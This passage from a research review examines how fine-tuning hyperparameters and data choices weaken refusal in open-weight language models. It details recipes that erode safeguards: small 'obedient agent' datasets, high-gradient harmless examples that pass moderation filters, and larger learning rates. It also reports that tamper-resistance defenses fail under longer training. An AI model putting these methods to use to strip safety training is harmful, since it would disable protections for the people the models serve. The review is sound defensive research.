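The larger factor made the Gemma and Llama models comply more often in all six comparisons. The data, learning rate and number of epochs stayed the same, so this is unusually clean evidence about update size. The Qwen model complied less after training than before, but it also became less willing to answer harmless requests, so it was probably losing general ability. Results were less regular for requests in the language of the training data. The larger factor raised Gemma's compliance from 42.5% to 60.3% in Portuguese but barely changed it in Hindi, from 43.3% to 42.0%.

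### The safety basin

Kim and colleagues explain their results with the "safety basin", an idea that Peng and colleagues introduced in 2024. Take a safety-trained model with weights θ, choose two random directions d₁ and d₂ of length 1, and move the weights along them:

f(a, b) = S(θ + a·d₁ + b·d₂)

The attack success rate (ASR) stays low and almost flat while the weights remain near their original values, then rises sharply once they move beyond some distance. On this account, small learning rates and large batches keep a model inside this low, flat region, or basin, during later fine-tuning, while large or noisy updates move it out.

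To test this, Kim and colleagues added random noise to the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat without any training. Refusal disappeared when the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.004, while usefulness declined only slowly. They also found that fine-tuned models further from the original weights tended to have a higher attack success rate (ASR). This correlation cannot show that distance caused the higher ASR, because those models were also trained with different settings.

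Merging gives better evidence. Kim and colleagues took a weighted average of the original and fine-tuned weights:

θ_merged = w · θ_original + (1 − w) · θ_fine-tuned

This shortens the update without changing its direction. Equal weights (w = 0.5) appear to have cut the attack success rate (ASR) to below 3% while usefulness stayed roughly the same, so for this update, how far the weights moved clearly mattered. The result also fits the argument in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* that later fine-tuning shifts safety behavior to less influential parts of the weights rather than erasing it.

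The direction in which fine-tuning moves the weights matters at least as much as the distance. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten "obedient agent" examples, which contain no harmful content but teach the model to call itself absolutely obedient. The batch size was 10, so each epoch was a single step. After three steps at a learning rate of 0.00005, the share of harmful answers rose from 0% to 54.2%. No weight could have moved by much more than 0.00015, which is less than a twentieth of the typical change from the noise that destroyed refusal. A basin wide enough to absorb random noise can therefore be very narrow in the direction of fine-tuning.

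Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, map this asymmetry. They define an alignment direction as the difference between the safety-trained weights and the weights of the unaligned model. Refusal survived much larger moves along this direction than along the direction of harmful fine-tuning. Their method adds a penalty to the training loss for any part of the update at right angles to the alignment direction:

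L = (task loss) + λ · ‖part of the update at right angles to the alignment direction‖²

In fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, of which zero to 20% were harmful, the penalty cut the average share of unsafe answers from 21.5% to 4.1% and left task accuracy about the same. With no harmful examples, models trained with ordinary LoRA gave unsafe answers only 2.4% of the time, and the penalty reduced this to 1.6%.

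Yang and colleagues support their choice of direction by showing that harmful updates are nearly at right angles to it (cosine similarity of about 0.0006), but almost any two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles in a space with millions of dimensions. If the alignment direction is one among millions, the penalty restrains movement in nearly every direction, and part of its benefit may come from keeping the weights close to where they started.

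Kim and colleagues found that a general penalty on large updates did not work well. On Dolly it lowered the ASR only from 15.96% to 14.42%, while MT-Bench fell from 4.46 to 3.81. On Alpaca the ASR did not change. This suggests that safety doesn't depend only on how far the weights move, since a penalty strong enough to reduce usefulness should then have preserved more refusal.

### What does the moving average do?

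Kim and colleagues' own remedy is an exponential moving average of the weights. After each training step, it combines the previous average with the newest weights:

average_t = η · average_{t−1} + (1 − η) · θ_t

Here η is the fraction of the new average that comes from the old one, not the learning rate. The method needed no safety data. With η = 0.25, it lowered the attack success rate to 2.70% after training on Dolly, compared with 4.62% for the best ordinary settings. After training on Alpaca, the rate was 3.08%.

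The printed rule cannot easily explain these results. The newest weights make up 75% of the average, the previous ones about 19% and those before them about 5%. The average lags behind training by η/(1 − η) steps, or a third of a step. After hundreds of steps, the original weights have almost no influence on it.

Perhaps the code continues training from the average, which Kim and colleagues neither state nor rule out. If u is the ordinary update, the new average would be:

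η · average + (1 − η) · (average − u) = average − (1 − η) · u

This is ordinary training with the learning rate multiplied by 1 − η. An η of 0.25 would lower the rate from 0.00002 to 0.000015, a modest change that a developer could make without any averaging.

A third possibility is that the code mixes the original weights back in after every step. Each step would then add an update and remove a fraction η of the total change so far. If all the updates were equal, the total could never exceed (1 − η)/η steps' worth of movement. Kim and colleagues tested several values of η, and also tried averaging only every five or ten steps, which makes it possible to compare the three readings:

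| | η = 0.01 | η = 0.25 | η = 0.4 | η = 0.25, every 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate average: lag behind training | 0.01 steps | 0.33 steps | 0.67 steps | 1.7 steps |
| Training continues from the average: learning rate multiplied by | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Original weights mixed back in: most movement possible | 99 steps | 3 steps | 1.5 steps | 15 steps |
| Measured ASR | 10.19% | 2.70% | 0.0% | 12.12% |

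Under the first two readings, η = 0.01 should have almost no effect, but the ASR was nearly six percentage points below the 15.96% of ordinary training. Under the second, averaging every five steps should also work as well as averaging every step, but it did not. Mixing in the original weights fits the ASR figures best, because the two runs whose weights could move least were by far the safest. It fits usefulness less well, because a model within 1.5 steps of its starting point should score about as high as the original, but the MT-Bench score at η = 0.4 was only 3.29. Random variation between runs could explain some of these differences.

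If the third reading is right, the moving average protects refusal by preventing most of the fine-tuning. The MT-Bench scores are also consistent with this. After training on Alpaca, the model scored 5.38 with the moving average, close to the 5.40 that Guan and colleagues measured for the original model in their own tests, and 4.98 without it. A developer would need to know whether the model had learned the new task before choosing this method over a lower learning rate.

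### Small batches and long runs are not always worse

Guan and colleagues found that medium-sized batches did the most damage when they trained on 100 harmless examples from Dolly, selected because they were especially likely to weaken refusal. Among batch sizes of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40, the average harm rating peaked between 10 and 20. If these runs lasted five epochs, as their main experiments did, a batch size of 2 meant 250 steps and a batch size of 40 only 15. The large batches may have allowed too few updates to weaken refusal fully, while the smallest may have overfitted the model so badly that its harmful answers were less useful.

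Guan and colleagues also mixed a few of the selected examples, 1% of the total, into 2,000 examples from Dolly and trained for one epoch. With this larger dataset, smaller batches led to substantially more harm, which is the usual pattern. Harm may therefore peak at medium batch sizes only when a model is trained repeatedly on a very small dataset.

On the 100 selected examples, harm rose with the learning rate and leveled off above 0.00005. A sweep that starts above that rate could lead researchers to conclude wrongly that the learning rate makes no difference.

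The effect of extra epochs depends on the language of the test. Hawkins and colleagues found that training for three epochs instead of one seldom changed compliance with harmful requests much in English, but often reduced it in the language of the training data. After five epochs, compliance frequently fell to zero, which they attribute to the models no longer working properly. Low compliance with harmful requests after a long run is therefore evidence of safety only if the model can still answer harmless ones.

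In some cases no learning rate helps. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three safety-trained models on about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages, each with an answer from OpenAI's o1-mini. Unlike ordinary later fine-tuning, this was meant to teach refusal, but the outcome was similar. In a typical run, the attack success rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma-2-2B and from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3-8B. For Llama-3-8B it rose from 12.5% to 13.9%, a difference within the variation between runs.

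None of the learning rates tested, from 0.00001 to 0.0002, produced an overall safety gain. Training for one to five epochs led to similar increases in attack success rate (ASR) or to more unintelligible answers. Full fine-tuning raised the Gemma model's ASR to 19.8%, almost as much as LoRA did. Removing the answers that discussed a sensitive topic carefully, and keeping only simple refusals, helped. ASR then fell below its starting level for Llama (to 5.9%) and Qwen (to 4.0%), and rose only to 12.0% for Gemma.

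### The same settings with different harmless data

Changing the harmless data can affect safety more than changing the settings. When Kim and colleagues trained on 15,000 examples from ORCA, a collection of detailed explanations written by OpenAI models, the ASR was 0.0%, compared with 15.96% for about the same number of examples from Dolly. The ORCA model also scored higher on MT-Bench (4.83 versus 4.46), so it was not safer simply because it was less useful. ORCA may preserve safety better because its answers come from safety-trained models and may resemble what Llama-2-7B-Chat already writes.

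Guan and colleagues give a more controlled comparison within a single dataset. They scored each example by the squared length of its gradient, adjusted the score so that it would not favor very short answers, and selected the 100 highest-scoring examples. Training used a learning rate of 0.00005, a batch of 20 and five epochs, so the model took only 25 steps. The average harm rating on HEx-PHI, from 1 to 5, changed as follows:

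| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| 100 random examples | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| 100 selected examples | 3.47 | 3.71 |
| Full dataset | 1.38 | 1.61 |

Fine-tuning on a hundred selected examples damaged safety far more than fine-tuning on the full dataset, whereas a hundred random examples did almost no damage. Three commercial or open moderation models, including Llama Guard, labeled all the selected Dolly examples safe, so a developer could not have found them by screening for harmful content.

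This may also explain why gradient clipping reduced the attack success rate on Dolly from 15.96% to 9.62% in Kim and colleagues' experiments. Clipping scales down any gradient above a set length. This reduces the influence of unusual batches, and the examples that Guan and colleagues found most damaging have long gradients.

*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes another way harmless data can weaken refusal. It rewrites harmless instructions so that the safety-trained model at first refuses them, then trains the model to give the ordinary answers. This teaches the model to switch from refusing to complying, and the paper studies when that switch carries over to harmful requests.

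Carefully selecting the fine-tuning examples does not always preserve safety. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), full fine-tuning on 100 harmless Alpaca examples raised one safety-trained model's ASR on HEx-PHI from 0% to 83.0%. With examples chosen because their gradients conflicted least with safety, the ASR was still 54.2%. These results seem to contradict Guan and colleagues' result for random examples, but the starting models differed, and how well refusal survives also depends on the safety training that produced it.

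### Does total weight movement explain the damage?

For a fixed dataset, runs that can move the weights further usually do more damage, but multiplying the learning rate by the number of steps is a poor way to predict it. That product, the ceiling, assumes that every step points the same way. If successive steps pointed in unrelated directions, the distance would instead grow with the square root of the number of steps, as in a random walk. Here are Qi and colleagues' eight Alpaca runs in order of this second estimate:

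| Learning rate | Batch size | Rate × steps | Rate × √steps | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 128 | 0.0078 | 0.00040 | 16.1% |
| 0.00002 | 64 | 0.016 | 0.00056 | 15.8% |
| 0.00002 | 32 | 0.031 | 0.00079 | 20.6% |
| 0.00005 | 128 | 0.020 | 0.00099 | 34.2% |
| 0.00002 | 16 | 0.063 | 0.0011 | 23.6% |
| 0.00005 | 64 | 0.039 | 0.0014 | 31.5% |
| 0.00005 | 32 | 0.078 | 0.0020 | 37.9% |
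| 0.00005 | 16 | 0.16 | 0.0028 | 46.4% |

The square-root estimate ranks the runs nearly in order of harm. The clear exception is the run with the higher learning rate and a batch size of 128. It did more damage than the run with the lower rate and a batch size of 16, even though both estimates of its movement are smaller. The learning rate therefore seems to matter beyond its effect on total movement, which would fit with large early steps causing much of the harm.

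Across datasets and methods, how far the weights move explains much less of the difference in harmful answers. The upper limit on that movement was about fifty times lower for the three steps on "obedient agent" examples than for the gentlest Alpaca run, but the three steps produced more than three times as many harmful answers. Qi and colleagues also tried prefix tuning, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains extra vectors that the attention layers read along with the prompt. After one epoch on Alpaca, 24.8% of the answers were harmful, so refusal can evidently fail even when the original weights don't move.

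How far a model's internal representations move during fine-tuning does not consistently predict how much safety it loses. Hawkins and colleagues took the difference between each model's average hidden states for harmful and harmless requests, and measured how far it shifted during training. The smallest shifts went with the largest increases in harmful compliance in both Llama models, but small shifts went with more refusal in the 4-billion-weight Gemma and Qwen models. Training in English usually caused the largest shift of any language, but often left compliance closest to its original level.

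A higher learning rate can also make a model safer when the behavior it overwrites is harmful. After weakening refusal with their selected examples, Guan and colleagues trained the model further on 2,000 clinical questions and answers. The average harm rating fell as the learning rate rose, from 3.39 at 0.000005 to 3.20 at 0.000008 and 2.78 at 0.00002.

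## Does deeper safety training survive later fine-tuning better?

Safety training that affects more of a response's tokens seems to better survive later fine-tuning on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful data still undoes much of it. The most direct evidence comes from a model that Qi and colleagues trained on recovery examples, in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. Researchers know much less about whether the learning rate or length of safety training affects how well it survives later fine-tuning.

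### Later fine-tuning also changes the first tokens most

If refusal depends mainly on the first few tokens, later fine-tuning can remove it by changing only the model's predictions for those tokens. In their 2024 paper on token depth, Qi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful answers, letting it respond to the HEx-PHI requests, and measuring the per-token KL divergence from the original chat model along those responses. After only a few fine-tuning steps, the divergence was large at the first tokens and much smaller at later ones. This is expected if safety training is shallow, because fine-tuning then has little to change after the first few tokens.

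Harmless data also produced the largest gradients at the first tokens, for a different reason. Chat models learn to open helpful answers with a stock phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the answers in a dataset of summaries or database queries start immediately. The model assigns low probability to these direct openings, so they produce large gradients. Qi and colleagues suggest that these updates also disrupt the refusal phrases, which occupy the same positions. Adding the stock phrase to every training answer would be one way to test this hypothesis.

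Ten steps of training on database queries raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 1.5% to 13.6%, and it reached only 14.9% by the end of the run, after more than 600 steps. With dialogue summaries, the ASR was 22.1% after ten steps and 25.5% at the end. The first ten steps caused almost nine tenths of the increase, which helps explain why a ten-step warm-up protected refusal so well on these datasets.

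### Holding the first tokens in place

The modified loss that Qi and colleagues tested alongside the warm-up limits how far the probabilities of the first tokens can change, and the constant β sets how strong that limit is. A very small β gives ordinary training. With a very large β, a token stops contributing to the training update almost as soon as it becomes more likely than it was at the start.

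The main version used larger values of β for the first five tokens than for the rest. Qi and colleagues also tried the same β at every position:

| Strength of the limit | ASR after harmful answers | ASR after dialogue summaries | Summary quality | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary loss) | 88.9% | 23.4% | 51.7% | 41.7% |
| 0.1 everywhere | 86.2% | 3.9% | 51.7% | 39.4% |
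| 0.5 everywhere | 7.2% | 3.5% | 49.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 everywhere | 0.5% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 2.1% |
| Strong on the first five tokens, weak afterwards | 4.6% | 3.2% | 50.1% | 37.4% |

The last two columns show how well the model learned the new task in separate runs on summaries and on school mathematics. A strong limit at every position kept the model safe but badly hurt its performance in mathematics, where the original model had scored 25.5%. Concentrating the limit on the first five tokens kept the model nearly as safe and preserved most of its usefulness. This supports the idea that refusal is lost at the start of the answer, although a moderate limit at every position gave fairly similar results.

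The runs with a limit apparently all included the warm-up, which alone accounts for most of the improvement after fine-tuning on dialogue summaries. On Google's Gemma model, fine-tuning on harmless data with the ordinary loss raised the attack success rate from 1.8% to at most 2.9%. Qi and colleagues trained Gemma at a quarter of the learning rate they used for Llama, so the lower learning rate may explain the small increase as well as the difference in models does.

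Protecting the first tokens preserves shallow safety but doesn't deepen it. The modified loss doesn't teach the model to return to a refusal once it has begun a harmful answer, so prefilling attacks should work about as well as before. The method also requires control over the later fine-tuning, which a company has when it fine-tunes models for its customers but a developer gives up by releasing the weights.

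Such a company can also include safety examples in later fine-tuning. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples and then fine-tuned it on school mathematics, after which its ASR was 66.0%. When they mixed in 250 stored safety examples and trained the model to reproduce its earlier logits on them, the ASR was 0.5%, but mathematics accuracy fell from 24.8% to 22.0%. Penalizing changes to the weights that mattered most for safety worked much less well, leaving the ASR at 44.8%. However, when a tenth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, the model that also trained on stored safety examples refused 14.4% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

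### Do recovery examples make refusal last?

To test whether greater token depth helps, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned both the original Llama-2-7B-Chat and their recovery-trained version on the same data with the ordinary loss:

| Later training data | Original model | Recovery-trained model | Original model, warm-up | Recovery-trained model, warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
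| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% | 3.3% | 1.5% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 0.9% | 2.9% | 0.9% |
| Answers as an "obedient agent" | 79.5% | 53.9% | 44.8% | 37.0% |
| Harmful answers | 88.9% | 55.2% | 89.4% | 51.5% |

The recovery-trained model had a lower attack success rate (ASR) in every row and learned the three harmless tasks about as well as the original did. Using warm-up in the later fine-tuning shrank the model's ASR advantage on harmless data to about two to three percentage points, so this one setting achieved most of what recovery training did.

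Deeper safety training could help by teaching a model to go back to refusing after it has started to comply. Suppose that after harmless fine-tuning, a model starts to comply with 30% of harmful requests. If it goes back to refusing in half of those cases, 15% of its answers to harmful requests end up harmful. If it does so in 95% of them, only 1.5% do. Fine-tuning on harmful data works against this recovery because it trains the model to continue harmful answers.

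The comparison doesn't prove that depth was the cause, because the 160 extra training steps may have made the usual refusal opening harder to undo. Qi and colleagues don't report a control model trained for as long on ordinary refusals alone, and they tested only one model. Combining recovery training with the modified loss didn't consistently improve results further.

### Elasticity: does the model spring back?

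Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that safety training is fragile because pretraining uses vastly more text. In their account, this imbalance causes further training to pull a model back toward its pretraining behavior, a property they call elasticity.

Their theory uses the fact that a model which predicts a text well can also compress it well. It treats the model as a compressor of limited size that has to handle three datasets at once: the pretraining data, the safety data and a small amount of later data. As the later data grow, the fit to both earlier datasets gets worse, but it gets worse much faster for the smaller one. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further:

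(size of pretraining data) × (change in fit to it) ∝ (size of safety data) × (change in fit to it)

If the pretraining data were 10,000 times larger, the fit to the safety data would deteriorate about 10,000 times as fast.

Taken literally, this formula predicts that doubling the safety data would halve the damage from the same disturbance. It does not include learning rate, batch size or number of steps, so it makes no prediction about extra epochs on the same data. It also describes a model that fits all the data together, whereas real training happens in stages.

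Ji and colleagues' own experiment suggests the opposite. They trained base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, and then on varying amounts of unsafe ones. The models trained on more safety data started safer but lost safety faster, and ended up less safe than those trained on less. After the initial drop, the decline slowed. They call this pattern "rebound", and it was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. In the spring analogy, safety data stretch the spring instead of stiffening it, so with more safety training it would return faster.

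Ji and colleagues also compared checkpoints saved during a single fine-tuning run. Training a later checkpoint to imitate an earlier one gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons. They take this as a sign that models resist moving away from pretraining. Some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327. The later checkpoint had also already trained on all of the earlier one's data, which could explain its lower loss without any pull toward pretraining.

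### Does more safety training last longer?

The rebound experiment used unsafe data, which directly oppose the safety training. *LoX* tested harmless data instead. It used DPO to train Llama-2-7B on four different amounts of safety data, then fine-tuned each resulting model on school mathematics. All four safety training runs lasted three epochs and used the same learning rate and batch size.

| Safety examples | Steps of safety training (approximate) | Ceiling (steps × learning rate) | ASR before mathematics | ASR after mathematics |
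|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22,500 | 530 | 0.0026 | 0% | 53% |
| 32,800 | 770 | 0.0039 | 0% | 32% |
| 45,000 | 1,060 | 0.0053 | 1% | 36% |
| 65,600 | 1,540 | 0.0077 | 0% | 15% |

All four models looked almost equally safe before the mathematics training, so an ordinary safety test would not have shown the difference. The trend is less certain than it looks in the table, because the test had only 100 requests and the paper also gives the first figure as 47% and as 33%. If 33% is correct, only the largest dataset made a clear difference.

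Other results in the same paper are mixed. After fine-tuning on Alpaca's general instructions, the Llama model with the most safety data had an ASR of 32%, compared with 69% for the one with the least. After fine-tuning on "obedient agent" answers, the order reversed, and the model with the most safety data had the higher ASR, 84.3% against 69.3%. That would fit the rebound account, since these answers train the model directly against refusing. A Mistral model showed the opposite pattern to Llama on two datasets. More safety data raised its ASR from 12% to 22% after mathematics and lowered it from 48.3% to 36.6% after "obedient agent" answers, although the three runs behind the 36.6% figure ranged from 0% to 68%.

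More examples also meant more training steps, so these experiments can't separate the effects of the two. No study appears to vary the learning rate of the safety training, or its number of steps on fixed data, and then measure how well the safety training survives later fine-tuning. This leaves a large gap in the argument that the optimizer's settings cause shallow safety.

Comparing studies doesn't settle whether deeper safety training survives later fine-tuning better. Qi and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 3.3% for Llama-2-7B-Chat after training on school mathematics, while Alssum and colleagues measured 66.0% for a model built from the same base with 10,000 safety examples. Meta's safety training was far more extensive, which may be why it lasted. However, Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned at a lower learning rate with a batch more than twelve times as large, and the two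 groups used different test requests and judges.

Indirect evidence comes from the method that *LoX* proposes, which enlarges the safety update without further training. It takes the weight change ΔW from safety training, finds its six strongest directions, and adds that part again, multiplied by 1.25:

W_new = W_base + ΔW + 1.25 · (part of ΔW along its six strongest directions)

For the Llama model with the most safety data, this lowered the ASR after later fine-tuning in every case:

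| Later training data | ASR without the extra update | ASR with it |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 11% | 0% |
| Alpaca | 32% | 9% |
| Dolly | 52% | 7% |
| Answers as an "obedient agent" | 84.3% | 42.3% |

The paper attributes this to the model moving away from the edge of its safety basin into a flatter region. A larger safety update can therefore last longer if it points in the right directions. A higher learning rate or a longer run might not have the same effect, because either could also enlarge the update in other directions. In the paper's experiments, enlarging all of ΔW rather than only the right directions made the output break down sooner.

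Even the six-direction version lowered the model's helpfulness score from 2.08 to 1.79 out of 5 before any later fine-tuning, and it shortened some refusals to a bare "No". The protection also depended on the later fine-tuning settings, and the enlarged update no longer helped at the highest learning rate tested for mathematics.

### How long do purpose-built safeguards hold?

Tamper-resistant training (TAR) is meant to keep a model's safeguards working after release. It simulates short fine-tuning runs during safety training and adjusts the weights so that the safeguard survives them. In its developers' tests, the protection lasted well beyond the length of the simulated runs, and simulating longer runs made it last even longer. The protection was inconsistent against some learning rates outside the simulated range and against methods such as LoRA that train only a few parameters. The gain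 for refusal was modest. The average attack success rate after later harmful training was 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for ordinary refusal training, and the model's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* cautions against relying too heavily on such methods in their current state. Its case studies covered TAR and RepNoise, which pushes the model's internal response to harmful text toward random noise. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) report in *A Few Steps Further* that changing the random seed, the learning-rate schedule, the prompt format or the data was enough to overturn earlier conclusions about both methods.

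In May 2026, Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when harmful fine-tuning continues. They applied six other defenses to four open-weight models, trained each combination at three learning rates, and measured harmfulness repeatedly on a scale from 0 to 1. In all 72 defended runs, the model ended more harmful than it was at release. Harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average. In most runs it rose during the first pass through the data, over the same range of training as in the undefended models. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, the defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

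One defense, VAA, kept harmfulness below 0.07 throughout on the Zephyr model. But at release, the defended model answered only 42.5% of general test questions correctly, compared with 66.4% for the undefended version. In some other runs, harmfulness rose while general ability fell, so the resulting model was less useful to an attacker. Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination once and used a single harmful dataset, so small differences between defenses may be chance, but the overall pattern is too consistent for that. Their explanation is that each defense assumes a limited kind of later training, such as a small change in the weights or a short simulated run, and longer training eventually exceeds those limits.

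Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data has lasted longer. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) does this instead of teaching the model to refuse afterwards. Later fine-tuning then has to teach the missing knowledge, which is harder than bringing back something the model already knows. In the elasticity account, the model would have no harmful pretraining behavior to return to. Ji and colleagues also consider cleaning the pretraining data effective, though not cost-effective. Filtering works best for harms that require specialized knowledge. It would do little against requests for insults or threatening messages, which a model can write using ordinary language skills.

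## How far can the comparisons between settings be trusted?

The largest reported effects of the learning rate on safety are too big and too consistent to be chance, but many smaller differences between settings are no larger than the differences between repeated runs with the same settings. Even a real difference can be attributed to the wrong cause, because changing the batch size or the rank usually also changes the number of steps or the best learning rate. Errors by the judge that scores the answers can also look like changes in safety.

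### How much do identical runs differ?

Each training run depends on a random seed, which sets the order of the training examples and, with LoRA, the adapter's starting values. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much the seed matters in later fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B for five epochs on 14,624 harmless examples from either Dolly or Alpaca, and repeated each run with five seeds. They also trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, which did much less damage to safety. They saved each model after every epoch and tested the resulting 150 checkpoints on the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench.

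The widest gap between seeds was for the Llama model after four epochs on Dolly, which complied with 73% of the requests in the lowest of five runs and 82% in the highest. That range suggests a standard deviation of about four points. The typical standard deviation is probably lower, since other settings varied less.

Part of the gap comes from the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. At a temperature of 0 it always picks the most likely token, so only the training differs between runs. At 0.7 the same model can refuse a request one time and comply the next. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made the fine-tuned Llama models comply more often on average. However, the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a comparison based on a single run could have shown the opposite. For Mistral, the temperature made no clear difference.

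In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave each of 75 base models with a billion weights the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. That order accounted for 19% of the variance in how often jailbreaks succeeded, and pretraining accounted for the rest. Their figures imply a standard deviation of about two percentage points from the safety training alone, so two single runs with identical settings could easily differ by up to six points.

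The spread is sometimes smaller. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), five identical runs on a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights gave refusal rates between 13% and 16%. Very small test sets widen the spread. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), two runs of one configuration gave refusal rates of 20% and 40%, but the test set had only ten prompts, so the runs differed by two answers.

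Repeating the training takes a lot of compute, so some researchers repeat only the test. *SHARD* (2026) sampled answers from each trained adapter five times, and acknowledges that this doesn't replace training with several seeds. Repeating only the test can miss much of the variation in results. In a LoRA study unrelated to safety, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), differences between training runs were about twice as large as the error that researchers usually report.

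### Which effects are larger than the noise?

The table compares the widest gap between seeds with effects from the sweeps of later fine-tuning discussed above. The first three rows come from Qi and colleagues' runs on Alpaca, and the next two from Kim and colleagues.

| What changed | Difference in harmful or non-refusing answers |
|---|---|
| Learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005, at four batch sizes | 15.7 to 22.8 points |
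| Batch size from 16 to 64, at two learning rates | 7.8 and 14.9 points |
| Batch size from 64 to 128, at two learning rates | 0.3 and 2.7 points |
| Default to best settings, Dolly | 11.3 points |
| Default to best settings, Alpaca | 10.4 points |
| Only the seed, most extreme case | 9 points |

The learning-rate effect is well above the noise and appeared at all four batch sizes, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The effect of raising the batch size from 16 to 64 is less certain at the lower learning rate, though it was in the same direction at both rates. The differences between 64 and 128 are too small to interpret. The comparison with the noise is rough, because the models and tests differed and because results usually vary less when nearly every run ends in a refusal.

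Searching for the best setting adds another bias. Suppose 108 settings had no effect and results varied by chance with a standard deviation of two points. The best run would still look about five points better than the average. To rule this out, researchers can retrain at the best setting with new seeds.

Small test sets also make comparisons between settings less certain. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that common safety tests contain only 100 to 500 prompts. If a model fails on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its true failure rate runs from about 42% to 58%. Testing two models on the same prompts removes part of this uncertainty from the comparison, but it does not remove the variation between seeds.

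Measures of usefulness are noisy too. Kim and colleagues report two MT-Bench scores, 3.88 and 4.46, for what appears to be the same run on Dolly, since the attack success rate is 15.96% in both places. That gap is larger than the one between their default settings (4.46) and their best settings (4.89), so the claim that both settings produced similarly useful models is uncertain.

### When the judge misreads the answers

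Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested how much the conclusions depend on the scoring. They fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models, with one to eight billion parameters, on five harmless datasets: general instructions, school mathematics, science problems with reasoning, multiple-choice science questions and true-or-false questions. They used LoRA ranks of 16 and 64, with adapters on either all linear layers or only two attention matrices, and saved the models after each of five epochs. They tested the models on 1,840 harmful prompts from several collections.

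Llama Guard usually flagged more answers as harmful after the first one or two epochs, then fewer in later epochs. Only the smallest Llama model became more harmful on average. Two of the datasets caused large swings in the Qwen models. After training on multiple-choice questions, the most accurate four-billion-parameter Qwen model apparently gave harmful answers to 48.7% of the prompts, up from 27.0% before training. For the larger Qwen model, the figure rose from 6.8% to 35.8%.

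Much of this apparent harm was a measurement error. The models had learned to answer with a single letter or word, and did so even when the prompt asked for something dangerous. One Llama model trained on true-or-false questions replied "FALSE" to a request for help destroying evidence of a murder, and Llama Guard labeled the reply unsafe. A higher learning rate or a longer run could therefore seem to eliminate refusals when it had only taught the model the answer format more thoroughly.

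Researchers can catch this by checking whether the answers make sense before scoring them. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to another language model. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) supports such a check with a different kind of experiment, which altered models' internal features directly. The judge had marked 30 incoherent answers in the paper's sample as unsafe, and all 30 were degenerate text.

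Judges can also score the same coherent answers differently, because refusal is not the same as harmlessness. On the smallest Llama model, Vishnubhotla and colleagues sometimes found that harmful answers became rarer between the first and last epochs while compliance, as scored by SORRY-Bench's own evaluator, became more common. This may help explain why Fraser and colleagues, who used that evaluator, found that safety stayed low or got worse after the first epoch. The two groups also used different learning rates and batch sizes, so the judge is probably not the whole explanation.

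The choice of test prompts can also reverse a result. After training on school mathematics, the larger Llama model gave far fewer harmful answers than the original on SORRY-Bench, but more on a set of clearly malicious prompts from BeaverTails.

Two judges can mark similar numbers of answers unsafe but disagree about which ones. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), Llama Guard marked 62 of 400 answers unsafe and a DeepSeek judge marked 49, but only 36 were marked unsafe by both. Chang and colleagues found a much larger error when they compared their judge with human labels. Correcting for it lowered the average jailbreak success rate from 52.8% to 27.8%, mostly because the judge had failed to recognize refusals.

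The judge's error can vary with the setting being tested, which matters more for comparisons than an error that affects all settings equally. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of the answers raised the share of harmful answers that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. Fine-tuning also changes a model's style, and some settings change it more than others.

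### Choosing settings by task accuracy first

Vishnubhotla and colleagues propose choosing the settings for later fine-tuning as a developer would, by accuracy on held-out examples of the new task, and measuring safety only afterwards. This avoids favoring a setting that keeps the model safe only because the model learns almost nothing.

They demonstrate the problem with SafeLoRA, a method that adjusts a finished LoRA update to bring it closer to the direction of the original safety training. These are the results for the larger Llama model on school mathematics:

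| Method | How they chose the checkpoint | Mathematics accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
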